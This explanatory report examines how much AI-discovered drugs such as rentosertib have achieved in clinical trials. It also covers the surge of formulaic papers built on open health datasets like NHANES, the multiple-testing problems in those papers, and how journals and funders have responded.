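A drug acts on a target, usually a protein that affects the disease. "AI-discovered" can mean that AI chose the target, designed the molecule, or both. If AI designs a molecule for a target that other drugs have already shown to matter, the main question is whether the new molecule is safe at a dose high enough to work. Researchers learn much of that in Phase 1. Choosing a new target means making a claim about what drives the disease, which researchers usually can't test until Phase 2. AI can also match an existing compound to a new disease, as Robin did with ripasudil.

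Only a few of the programmes that Roland describes used AI to find both the target and the molecule. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the best-known drug of this kind. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, lung scarring that has no known cause and usually kills within a few years. Existing drugs slow the scarring but don't stop it.

### How Insilico found rentosertib

Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) describe in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* how Insilico's target-finding software, PandaOmics, combined molecular data from patients' tissue with maps of how proteins interact and text from papers, trial records and grant applications. Several models each ranked genes as possible targets. The company's scientists restricted the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that are relatively easy to block with drugs, and filtered the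 results for novelty. A kinase called TNIK ranked first. Earlier research had linked it to several processes that drive scarring, but Ren and colleagues say nobody had studied it as a target for treating this disease.

Insilico had tested the software by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it predicted the targets that drug companies took up later. The test is fast and sensible, but it measures whether the software can predict the industry's interests, and many targets that interest the industry turn out to be wrong.

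A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to fit the pocket where TNIK binds ATP, the cell's fuel. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The first good binders dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down quickly. Further rounds of design and testing produced rentosertib, which reduced scarring in mice and rats.

Rentosertib blocks TNIK most strongly, but at higher concentrations it also blocks other kinases involved in scarring. One of these is a receptor for TGFβ, the protein that triggered scarring in the Co-Scientist liver test. Blocking these other kinases might make rentosertib a better drug, but it also means that a successful trial would not prove that TNIK was the right target.

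| Step | Date | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Project begins | about August 2019 | |
| Insilico chooses the candidate | February 2021 | 18 |
| Phase 1 begins | February 2022 | 12 |
| Phase 2a begins | about June 2023 | 16 |
| Nature Medicine publishes Phase 2a results | June 2025 | 24 |
| Phase 3 begins | September 2026 | 15 |

Insilico Medicine says drug discovery usually takes 2.5 to 4 years to reach a candidate. Rentosertib took 18 months, which would be a saving of 1 to 2.5 years. The company's 22 candidates from 2021 to 2024 took 12 to 18 months on average, and chemists had to make only about 60 to 200 molecules per project. The comparison with usual timelines is the company's own, and projects vary widely in difficulty, but a saving of a year or more is plausible. Rentosertib's 67 months from candidate to Phase 3 show no similar acceleration.

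### What 71 patients can show in 12 weeks

A Phase 1 trial tested rentosertib in 78 healthy people, and a separate one in China gave similar results. The Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Doctors randomly assigned them to a placebo or to one of three doses (30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day) for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting.

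The trial's main goal was to test safety, and it met that goal because side effects were about equally common in all four groups. However, Buntz (2025), in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, reports that seven patients dropped out because of liver injury or dysfunction. Four of them were also taking nintedanib, one of the existing drugs. Only 12 of the 18 patients (67%) on the highest single dose completed the course, compared with 88% on placebo.

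The result that attracted attention was a secondary outcome, the change in forced vital capacity (FVC), which is the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. FVC rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. The Nature Medicine paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the first change and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the second. The gap between the groups is 119 mL, but combining the two intervals gives a range for the true gap from slightly below zero to about 245 mL, so the drug may have helped a lot or not at all.

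One unusual patient can shift the average substantially in groups this small. Two patients, one of them on placebo, had FVC readings that differed by more than 600 mL between the screening visit and the start of treatment, which suggests that at least one reading was wrong. An error of 600 mL in one person moves the average of 17 people by 35 mL. This probably explains why Insilico's first announcement, in 2024, reported an average loss of 62.3 mL in the placebo group instead of the later figure of 20.3 mL. Live in the Future's *173 AI-Designed Drugs Are Now in Human Trials* still gives the older, larger gap of about 160 mL between the drug and placebo groups.

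The dropouts also make the benefit less certain. One of the trial's analyses filled in their missing measurements by assuming they would have done as well as similar patients who stayed. If they were actually doing worse, the true benefit was smaller than that analysis estimated. The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three, and picking the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the effect.

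Some other evidence suggests that the drug works. In the high-dose group, blood levels of several proteins linked to scarring fell, and these changes accompanied improvements in FVC. But the analysis was exploratory, and with many proteins to choose from, a few would have moved in the right direction by chance.

A trial of this size is likely to find common side effects but may miss rare ones. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 20 has a 94% chance of appearing at least once among the 54 who took the drug. The chance falls to 24% for a side effect that occurs in one patient in 200. Twelve weeks is also too short to reveal harm that builds up slowly, or to show whether patients live longer. Zuojun Xu, who led the trial, said that larger studies would have to confirm the findings.

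### Earlier lung drugs that failed after promising small trials

An earlier lung fibrosis drug gives reason for caution. Ziritaxestat, which does not appear to have been discovered by AI, also went through a 12-week Phase 2a trial, with 23 patients. *Advances in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis diagnosis and treatment* reports that FVC rose by 25 mL on the drug and fell by 70 mL on placebo, a gap of 95 mL. But two later Phase 3 trials stopped early because the drug did not slow the loss of lung capacity and more patients died on it than on placebo, according to *The future of clinical trials in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*.

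AJMC's *Overcoming Failures*, a report on a conference talk by the lung specialist Luca Richeldi, describes two more drugs that looked good in Phase 2 and failed in Phase 3. One of them, pamrevlumab, had seemed to cut the loss of lung capacity by about 70% over 48 weeks, so good results in a longer Phase 2 trial don't guarantee success in Phase 3 either. Richeldi blames small groups, short trials and outliers, among other things. Companies also advance only the drugs whose early trials went well, which favours lucky results, as in the cancer and Brazilian replication projects.

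Bexotegrast succeeded in a 12-week trial, but in a larger trial its advantage over placebo shrank by week 24, from 72 mL to 58 mL at one dose and from 46 mL to 8 mL at the other, according to Fierce Biotech's *Pliant ends lung disease program after assessing rise in adverse events*. The company abandoned the drug for this disease because of safety. Patients whose disease got worse did so after 33 weeks on average, long after a 12-week trial would have ended.

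Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial is designed to test whether the same thing happens again. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September. Drug Target Review reports that the trial will enrol 320 patients across China and treat them for 52 weeks, with the annual rate of decline in FVC as the main measure. If enrolment takes the recent industry average of 16.3 months, the last patient will finish treatment in early 2029.

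Insilico's trial, with 320 patients, is small for a Phase 3 trial in this disease. Nerandomilast showed a benefit in 1,177 patients from 36 countries. If half of Insilico's patients receive a placebo and yearly changes in FVC have a standard deviation of about 250 mL, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of about 78 mL a year. It should therefore confirm a large effect, but could miss a modest one that still matters to patients. It will not show whether the drug works equally well outside China, although Insilico also registered a 12-week trial in 60 adults in the United States.

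### Which checks stopped the other candidates

The table sets rentosertib beside five other drugs that people often describe as AI-discovered.

| Drug and disease | What software did | Deciding check so far | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, lung fibrosis | Chose target, designed molecule | None yet | Phase 3 began in September 2026 |
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Helped design molecule | Phase 3 | Benefit confirmed, FDA decision due |
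| REC-994, malformed brain vessels | Matched an existing compound to the disease | Long-term extension of Phase 2 | Dropped in May 2025 |
| BEN-2293, eczema | Chose targets | Phase 2a | No significant benefit, dropped in 2023 |
| EXS-21546, cancer | Designed molecule | Phase 1/2 | Dropped in 2023 over doubts about a safe and effective dose |
| SGR-2921, leukaemia | Helped design molecule | Phase 1 | Halted in August 2025 after two deaths |

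REC-994, a drug candidate for cerebral cavernous malformation, is the most instructive failure. The disease causes clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain. Recursion, a company that uses AI to analyse images of cells, found the drug by screening known compounds on cells that mimicked the disease. Recursion (2024) announced in September that a 12-month randomised Phase 2 trial had met its main goal of safety and shown encouraging trends on brain scans. RTTNews later reported that lesions had shrunk in 50% of patients on the higher dose and in 28% on placebo.

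The trial had 62 patients in three groups of about 20. If the drug did nothing, a gap at least that wide in either direction would still occur about one time in six. Recursion could have used the trend to justify a larger trial, but it had also designed a check that didn't require one. After the first year, patients on placebo switched to the drug. If REC-994 worked, they should have shown the same improvement.

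According to the company statement in Alliance to Cure's *Recursion’s REC-994* (2025), the earlier trends faded in patients who stayed on the higher dose and never appeared in those who switched to it from placebo. Global Genes adds that the group's results were indistinguishable from earlier records of untreated patients. The switch served as a small replication within the original trial and made a much larger one unnecessary. Alliance to Cure, a patient group, has since taken over the drug and is studying who responded and why. Some subgroup may benefit, but a search through 62 patients will almost always turn up a group that seems to have done well, so any such finding would need a new trial.

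BEN-2293, an ointment developed by BenevolentAI, failed sooner. The company used its software to choose the drug's targets. In 2023 it reported that the Phase 2a trial had met its safety goal but that the ointment had not reduced itch or inflammation significantly more than placebo. Rentosertib, REC-994 and BEN-2293 all met their primary endpoint in Phase 2, but that endpoint was safety, so meeting it is not evidence that any of them works.

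IntuitionLabs reports that Schrödinger stopped its trial of SGR-2921 after two treatment-related deaths. The company's software had helped design the molecule, but this evidently did not prevent serious harm. Although AI-discovered drugs pass Phase 1 more often on average, each one still needs a Phase 1 trial.

### Zasocitinib: a better molecule for a known target

Zasocitinib has gone further in clinical trials than any of the others. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that helps drive the inflammation in psoriasis. Nimbus Therapeutics designed the drug with Schrödinger, and Takeda later bought the drug. Chovatiya (2026), in *Q&A*, describes two Phase 3 trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients, that compared it with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill. AJMC (2026) reports that between 25% and 33% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, and that more than 90% of those who responded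 kept the benefit through week 60.

A third trial compared zasocitinib directly with deucravacitinib, the only TYK2 drug already on the market. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib (Campbell, 2026, in *EADV 2026*). The FDA has given the application a priority review, and a decision is expected in mid-March, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

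This is strong evidence that zasocitinib works, but what it shows about AI depends on how AI is defined. Schrödinger's software mainly uses physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to its target, with machine learning to extend the calculations to more molecules. Someone who counts only generative AI would leave zasocitinib out, which is how Insilico can call its own trial the first Phase 3 trial of a generative AI drug. AI also had little to do with the choice of target. Dermatology Times notes that deucravacitinib works by the same mechanism, so blocking TYK2 was already known to help patients. The direct comparison is good evidence that computers can help chemists make a better molecule for a proven target, but it provides almost no evidence about AI's ability to find new targets.

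### How many are in trials, and how many succeed

Counts of AI-discovered drugs vary with the definition. The blog Live in the Future gives a rough figure of more than 173 in human trials in early 2026, with 15 to 20 due to enter Phase 3 during the year. According to IntuitionLabs, a 2024 analysis counted 67 out of 6,147 drugs in clinical development, or about 1%. The number has probably grown a good deal since then, but the two counts may not include the same kinds of drug.

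*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) is also the source of the success rates people still quote most often. The table compares them with the newer IQVIA figures that Roland reports and with the averages for all drugs from Sertkaya and Berger.

| Phase | AI-discovered, 2024 estimate | AI-enabled at small companies, 2026 | All drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 80–90% | 75% | 60.2% |
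| Phase 2 | about 40% | similar to comparable companies | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 | too few to measure | too few to measure | 65.5% |

The 2024 estimate for Phase 2 was based on about ten drugs, four of which succeeded. With so few drugs, the true success rate could be from about 12% to 74%. The Phase 1 estimate was based on more drugs, but the newer and more carefully vetted figure of 75% is a better guide. Estimates of the usual Phase 1 success rate also vary widely, and Dubach gives 40% to 65%, so the size of AI's advantage is uncertain.

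"Success" in these figures generally means that a drug advanced to the next phase. A good drug can therefore count as a failure if its company runs out of money, and an optimistic company can push a weak drug forward. If optimism fully explained the high Phase 1 success rate, more AI drugs should fail in Phase 2. Roland points out that this has not happened, which suggests that at least part of the Phase 1 advantage is real. Success rates across the whole industry, however, have not changed.

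### How much time faster discovery saves

If discovery takes 2.5 to 4 years, as Insilico says, and clinical development takes ten, the average in 2025, the total is 12.5 to 14 years. If AI cut discovery to three months, the total would fall to 10.25 years, which is 73% to 82% of the original time. Even instant discovery would leave the ten years of clinical development. This estimate omits animal safety tests, which would make the remaining share slightly higher.

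Rentosertib's history supports the same conclusion. If Insilico had found the molecule on the first day of the project, Phase 3 could have begun in March 2025 instead of September 2026. Those 18 months would matter to people with a disease that kills within a few years. But Insilico would still have needed five and a half years to get from the candidate to Phase 3, and would then still have had to run the decisive trial.

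### Would better candidates mean fewer failed trials?

The main hope is that AI will choose better drug targets, more than that it will speed up discovery. Ren and colleagues argue that a badly chosen target often leads to an expensive failure in Phase 2 years later. If AI chose better targets, companies would run fewer trials that are bound to fail, and the time saved and patients spared could matter far more than faster discovery. The reasoning is sound, but the size of the savings depends on which phase's success rate improves.

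Sertkaya and Berger's figures show why. If each phase consists of one trial of average size, the industry needs about 2,630 trial patients for every drug approved, including patients in trials of drugs that fail. Raising the Phase 1 success rate from 60.2% to 75%, with everything else unchanged, cuts that number by 3%, to about 2,550, because Phase 1 trials are small. Raising the Phase 2 rate from 35.9% to 50% instead cuts it by 17%, to about 2,200, because fewer patients go into Phase 2 trials of drugs that don't work.

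So far, AI has produced the first kind of improvement but not the second. Better Phase 1 results make the queue for trials longer in the short run. Out of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1, 75 would go on to Phase 2 instead of 60, and each needs a trial with about 235 patients. About 16 of the 100 would eventually reach the market instead of 12 or 13, but hospitals would have to run about a quarter more Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials.

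ProMarket makes a similar argument from an investor's point of view. Many companies can now generate molecules, so the larger reward lies in using AI to identify which targets drive a disease, which patients will respond, and how to run smaller trials. The article offers little evidence that AI can do these things yet. With REC-994 and BEN-2293, AI picked the wrong treatment or target. But people also pick wrong ones most of the time, and two failures are about what the usual Phase 2 failure rate would predict.

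The evidence that AI doesn't choose better targets is weaker than it looks, because so few of the drugs in the comparison had AI-chosen targets. If AI doubled the success rate of new targets but companies mostly used it to design molecules for old ones, the average Phase 2 success rate would hardly change. A fair test would compare drugs with AI-chosen targets to drugs with equally novel targets chosen by people. No published comparison of this kind has enough drugs to answer the question. One approval wouldn't answer it either, because about one in eight drugs that enter Phase 1 usually reaches the market, so a group of 173 would produce some successes even if AI didn't improve the odds.

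### The supply of patients

Trials also compete for patients. According to AJMC, Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis enrolled just over 8,500 people in total over about a decade. One new Phase 3 trial, which began in July 2026 and compares two versions of an older drug, has a target of about 1,100, according to Pharma Focus Europe's *Celea Therapeutics Doses First Patient in Global Phase 3 SURPASS-IPF Trial* (2026). If AI produced ten good candidates for this disease and each needed a trial of that size, they would need about 11,000 patients, more than all the earlier trials combined.

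Not everyone with the disease is eligible for a trial. The July trial accepts only people who are not taking another drug against scarring, whereas 78% of those in the nerandomilast trial were already taking one. As treatments improve, fewer patients will be willing to go without them. A new drug tested on top of an effective one has less room to show a benefit, so researchers need larger trials to detect it.

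Companies could recruit fewer patients by testing several drugs against one shared placebo group. Ten separate trials, each with 550 patients on a drug and 550 on placebo, would need 11,000 people, but one trial of all ten drugs with the same group sizes would need 6,050. Researchers could also compare the drugs with each other under the same conditions. However, rival companies would have to agree on a common design, and every patient would still have to take a drug or placebo for a year.

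Trials take so long that their results always reflect the work of old software. PandaOmics ranked TNIK first in about 2019, and the Phase 3 trial will probably not show whether rentosertib works until 2029. If one of today's much more capable models chose a target in December 2026, trials at the same pace would not show whether a drug against it works until about 2036.

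## The surge of papers from a US health survey: what happened to peer review

A claim that some food, chemical or blood marker is linked to a disease can reach the public after peer review alone, whereas a drug has to pass human trials before doctors can prescribe it. Since 2022, journals have published thousands of such claims based on open health data, many of which follow the same few templates. The data are usually real and the calculations are often correct. Reviewers see one manuscript at a time, so they have little chance of noticing problems with the set as a whole.

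### A quarter of a million possible papers

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) tracks the health of the US population. Its staff aim to recruit about 10,000 new people for each two-year round. They interview and examine these people and run laboratory tests. Anyone can download most of the results for free. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 700 variables in the latest round and lists five free software packages that fetch or analyse the data.

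A paper of the form "factor X is associated with disease Y" needs only two of these variables. There are 244,650 ways to pair 700 variables, and even if no two were related, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 12,000 pairs. Many pairs make no sense as a factor and a disease, but an analyst can create more options by looking only at women, people over 60, or certain years. Mainous (2025), in *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*, suspects that some groups build a matrix of variables and correlate them until something is significant. A language model can write the code and the text.

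NHANES examines each person only once, so it usually can't show whether the factor or the disease came first. Researchers can even swap the two. Suchak and colleagues found that one paper treated C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, as the factor and another treated it as the outcome.

### From four papers a year to 190

Suchak and colleagues searched two databases for papers whose titles contained "NHANES", a word such as "association", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". Two researchers screened the results and a third settled disagreements. They kept 341 papers, from 147 journals, that linked a single factor to a health condition. Journals published about four of these papers a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

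The search was deliberately narrow and will have missed papers with other kinds of title. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of NHANES papers of every kind doubled, from 2,535 in 2022 to 5,182 in 2024.

Many of the 341 papers used only some of the available years of data. Suchak and colleagues examined 14 papers on one inflammation index, calculated from blood cell counts, and found that ten had done this. Two of the 14 linked the index to diabetes. One used data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although both could have used data from 1999 to 2020.

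Some of these choices may be innocent. The pandemic cut short the 2019–2020 round, which gave authors a reason to stop at 2018. But the ten rounds from 1999 to 2018 contain 55 unbroken ranges of years, and a reader can't tell whether the authors chose one in advance or tried several and kept the best.

### How to correct for many tests

A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real link. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If they test many factors, some will look significant by chance, so they need a stricter rule.

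The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of accepted results that are false. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one its own limit:

limit = (rank ÷ number of tests) × false discovery rate

The researcher then finds the last p-value in the list that is within its limit and accepts that result and all those above it. The table shows five tests with a false discovery rate of 5%.

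| Rank | p-value | Below 0.05? | Limit | Within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | yes | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | yes | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | yes | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.041 | yes | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | 0.20 | no | 0.05 | no |

Four of the five p-values are below 0.05, but only three results remain significant after correction for multiple testing. If five teams had each tested one factor and written a separate paper, nobody would have applied the correction, and the fourth result would have counted as a discovery.

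Suchak and colleagues found 28 papers that each linked depression to one factor, and none had corrected for the other 27 tests. When they treated the papers as a single set of tests, only 13 of the links remained statistically significant. Those 13 included blood cadmium and poor dental health, while vitamin D was among the 15 that did not hold up.

They used a stricter method, Benjamini–Yekutieli, which remains valid however the tests are related to each other. For 28 tests, it makes every p-value limit about 3.9 times smaller. The choice matters a lot here because the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg correction would have kept all 28 results. The highest p-value was 0.044, which is below that correction's limit of 0.05 for the last result in any list.

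Even so, the ordinary correction may not be right, because it needs every test that researchers ran, and journals mostly publish positive results. If researchers had tried 100 factors and the other 72 had shown no link, Benjamini–Hochberg would have left the same 13 links. Suchak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can work out the true number of tests, so 13 is more a reasonable illustration than a measurement.

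Links that remain significant after correction for multiple tests can still be misleading. Maupin and colleagues cite an NHANES study in which the link between vitamin D and depression disappeared once the researchers accounted for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food. Three papers reporting the simple link had 30 citations between them, compared with two for the more careful study. No correction for multiple tests would catch this error, because a link that really comes from poverty can have a tiny p-value if the survey is large enough. Rerunning the analysis on the open data would take an afternoon, but it would not catch the error either.

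### Are AI and paper mills responsible?

Timing is the main evidence that AI contributed to the surge, and it is mixed. Single-factor papers rose from about four a year to 33 in 2022, but OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 30 of that year, so chatbots can't explain that first jump. The free software packages and earlier papers that authors could copy are more likely causes. The larger rises in 2023 and 2024 are more consistent with AI use, but Suchak and colleagues did not test the papers for AI-written text.

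Maupin and colleagues showed that language models can help rewrite published papers so that plagiarism software doesn't flag them. They asked the models to reword three NHANES papers and changed the numbers to suit a slightly different group of people. Each paper took about two hours, most of it spent correcting the models' mistakes. They ran the new versions through iThenticate, a program that many publishers use to detect plagiarism. Overall similarity was between 14% and 26%, and no single source accounted for more than 5%, so none of the papers would have raised an automatic warning. The team did not send the papers to journals, so the test doesn't show whether editors or reviewers would have stopped them.

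Paper mills are businesses that sell manuscripts, or places on the author list, to researchers who need publications. The best evidence of their involvement is repetition. Maupin and colleagues found 411 NHANES papers that tested the same factor against the same condition as another paper, including 12 published in 2022 and 198 in 2024. Six papers in one year linked chronic kidney disease to the same score for diet and lifestyle. Authors often submitted the matching papers at almost the same time, and *Frontiers in Nutrition* accepted repeat pairings 29 times.

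Maupin and colleagues see no plausible explanation for the surge except that different customers bought papers from the same sellers. That seems too strong. They concede elsewhere that they can't distinguish paper mills from inexperienced researchers who use AI, and two people who ask the same chatbot for an NHANES topic might well get the same answer.

Only two of the 25 single-factor papers from 2014 to 2020 had a lead author in China, compared with 292 of the 316 published since. This is weak evidence of paper mills, because honest researchers under pressure to publish could use the same quick method. Publishers hold better evidence, such as email addresses and files that recur across supposedly unrelated submissions.

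### Eight more datasets

NHANES is a fairly mild case. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) counted papers that mentioned any of 36 health datasets. For each dataset, it used the trend up to 2022 to forecast the number of papers in later years. It flagged nine datasets where the number in 2025 was well above the forecast and titles had become more alike.

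| Dataset | Contents | Who can use it | Papers in 2025 relative to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | US deaths and other health statistics | anyone | 17.4 times |
| TriNetX | hospital records | licensed institutions | 8.0 times |
| FAERS | reports of suspected drug side effects | anyone | 5.6 times |
| FinnGen | genes and health in Finland | approved applicants, some results open | 5.5 times |
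| Global Burden of Disease | estimates of illness and death | anyone | 3.2 times |
| CHARLS | survey of older people in China | approved applicants | 2.9 times |
| NHANES | US health and nutrition | anyone | 2.4 times |
| UK Biobank | genes and health in Britain | approved applicants, some results open | 2.3 times |
| MIMIC | intensive care records | approved users | 2.3 times |
| "Genomics", for comparison | | | 1.4 times |

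Researchers published 23,005 papers using the nine datasets in 2025, 11,577 more than forecast. The forecast already allowed for growth of about half since 2022. Spick and colleagues did not review the papers individually, so the 11,577 is not a count of bad papers. Some of the extra work is surely good, and UK Biobank, for example, released new data during the period.

Papers on CDC WONDER with a senior author in Pakistan rose from one to 553, while most of the growth in TriNetX papers came from the United States, often from medical schools. *The uncomfortable truth an explosion of papers reveals* (2026), a guest post on Retraction Watch, connects the growth in TriNetX papers to many journals' requirement that authors declare they had full access to all the data.

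Papers based on FAERS, the FDA's database of side-effect reports, could do the most direct harm, because a false alarm might lead someone to stop taking a drug they need. Doctors and patients report side effects voluntarily, and many go unreported, so the database can't show how common a side effect is. A report alone also doesn't show that the drug caused the problem. The number of published studies that searched FAERS for warning signs rose from about 100 in 2021 to 600 in 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025).

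Weak papers can also influence medical practice indirectly. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) covers an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers connected to one suspected paper mill, many of them cited in clinical guidelines, patents and policy documents. GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) warns people who write systematic reviews, which combine all the studies on a question, that their searches will now bring up many formulaic papers. It advises them to look for signs such as implausibly large effects and no correction for multiple tests.

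### Where the reviewers' time goes

The number of reviewers has not kept up with the number of papers. *Desk Rejection Decisions*, from the International Journal of Public Health, estimates that the number of public health papers has grown by about 7% a year since 2000, excluding a pandemic peak. At that rate, the number doubles every ten years. The share of scientists who accept the journal's invitations to review fell sharply during the pandemic and has stayed low. *Most science is published from countries lacking in democracy* also describes reviewers as overworked and qualified ones as hard to find.

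If two reviewers spent five hours each on every one of the 11,577 extra papers, they would use about 116,000 hours, or nearly 70 years of full-time work. This rough estimate leaves out manuscripts that journals rejected and authors sent elsewhere. Maupin and colleagues needed two hours to produce a paper, so a paper mill could use up ten hours of reviewers' time with two hours of its own.

Letters to medical journals have increased too, since they are short and usually need no data. *The crisis of manufactured scholarship* cites a 376% increase in the number of authors who published ten or more letters in their first year of writing them. Editors report receiving near-identical criticisms within days of a study's publication. Sorting the useful letters from the rest takes time that editors could spend on research papers.

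Some reviewers use AI themselves. Google DeepMind says organisations often ban this but many reviewers do it in secret. The American Association for Cancer Research ran detection software on reviews for its journals and found probable AI text in about 5% of those from 2024, when it had already banned the practice. Detectors make mistakes, and some reviewers may have used AI only to polish their English. The figure is two years old, and the true share is probably higher now.

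The more serious risk is that reviewers let AI judge papers for them. A model might detect a missing correction or a misused survey weight faster than a tired human would, but two reviewers who use the same model no longer provide independent opinions.

### Invented references and misused data

Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist. In 2025, Jake Linardon of Deakin University and his colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health, and about a fifth of its 176 references were invented. Almost half of the real ones contained errors. GPT-4o is now old, and models that can search the literature should do better. But such mistakes have already reached official documents. In May 2025, the news site NOTUS found that a US government report on children's health had cited several studies that did not exist.

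This is one of the easiest errors to catch. A person can check that a reference exists in about a minute, and software can check a whole list almost instantly. Checking whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it takes much longer. At ten minutes each, 40 references would take nearly seven hours, more than the five assumed above for an entire review. The carnosine error in the Kosmos audit was one of these harder errors to catch.

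Authors can also misdescribe real data. *Our dataset does not contain EEG data* (Wolsink, 2026) describes three papers that tested ways to detect lies from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. One of the two datasets they used was Wolsink's, which contains no EEG. Anyone who had opened it could have seen this, but the papers still passed peer review. After Wolsink posted a public comment, a decision to retract took only three days.

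In another case, a journal happened to send Dorothy Bishop a manuscript that used brain scans she had put online four years earlier. When she received it in August, she recognized the data from the abstract, according to Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026), and she knew the scans well enough to see that the authors had misused them. Few reviewers know a dataset that well, and many don't open the data at all.

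### What journals, preprint servers and funders have done

Journals have mostly tried to stop formulaic papers before they reach reviewers. Byrne and Stender (2025) note in *More science friction for less science fiction* that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed some journals, and recommend ways to recognise these manuscripts early. Suchak and colleagues offer editors a ready-made letter for rejecting such papers.

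In July 2025, the journal *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* stopped accepting the usual kind of FAERS study. The publisher Frontiers now requires authors who use public datasets to validate their results independently. The publisher PLOS has set common standards for the research question and the age of the data. According to NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*, two major publishers automatically reject most papers based on public health datasets. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (Rudan, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead provides a checklist for authors.

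Preprint servers, which post manuscripts before peer review, face the same problem. Enssib's *Les éditeurs sévissent face aux réutilisations inappropriées de bases de données publiques* reports that in late 2025, arXiv stopped posting computer science review articles unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. Many of the rejected articles were little more than lists of references, some irrelevant to the subject. The rule does not cover biology or medicine.

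Funders have the same trouble with grant applications, because a well-written proposal is no longer evidence of careful thought. Since September 2025, NIH has limited each lead researcher to six applications a year, after some had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Britain's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants. Interviews are harder to automate but take more of everyone's time, and Google DeepMind points out that they may favour experienced scientists.

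Nobody appears to have published a good measurement of whether these measures work. McDonald's *When it comes to open health data, how open is too open?* relays a report that journals have rejected thousands of papers, but researchers can resubmit a rejected paper elsewhere. Maupin and colleagues suspect that the limits have diverted the flow of papers rather than reduced it. The 2025 totals can't settle this, since most of the rules took effect in mid-2025 and a typical paper spends three or four months in review. Totals for 2026 will be more informative, especially if researchers compare journals that adopted limits with similar ones that didn't.

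### Do the limits block honest work?

A blanket ban would certainly block some sound papers. If all 11,577 extra papers in 2025 were worthless and all the others were sound, a ban on the nine datasets would have stopped about 11,400 sound papers along with the worthless ones. Suchak and colleagues themselves say that many of the single-factor links remained significant after correction and were of scientific interest.

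Rules about the age of data have a similar drawback. A study of whether a chemical in the blood predicts death 20 years later has to use blood samples that are 20 years old. But Rumi Chunara of New York University, who sometimes uses public datasets, told Science that the new policies were reasonable and should lead to better research.

Researchers also disagree about open access to the data. Lumbard and Routledge (2025), in *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*, argue that open data are a frontline defence against fraud because outsiders can check the results. A few months later, Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, argued that free data can help bad actors as well as honest scientists and need some protection. NCHS (2026), the agency that runs NHANES, intends to keep its data public, as US law requires by default.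 It has instead published a list of common errors for editors and reviewers to look for, such as treating the participants as a simple random sample, which makes results look more precise than they are.

The table of datasets gives some support to the side that favours openness. Researchers need approval or a licence for the full data in five of the nine, and papers on those surged too. UK Biobank and FinnGen are a weak test of whether requiring approval prevents a surge, because many of the formulaic papers used summaries that anyone can download. But CHARLS and MIMIC have no such public summaries, and papers on them still more than doubled.

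Spick and colleagues propose combining controlled access with preregistration, which requires researchers to record their planned analysis before they see the data. Preregistration addresses the actual problem because it would show how many links a team set out to test. It would work less well for NHANES, where anyone can download the data, find a link and then register it as a prediction.

Genetics offers a more encouraging precedent. Most early links between genes and diseases failed to replicate, but the field recovered by adopting far stricter thresholds for significance and checking results in new groups of people. The Frontiers rule applies the second remedy, which can make a positive result far more convincing, as the earlier example of retesting showed. But a second dataset won't help if poverty distorts the results from both datasets in the same way, and some honest authors will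 have no second dataset because only one survey measured the chemical they study.

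## Enzyme functions and tumour microbes: two published machine-learning results that misled researchers

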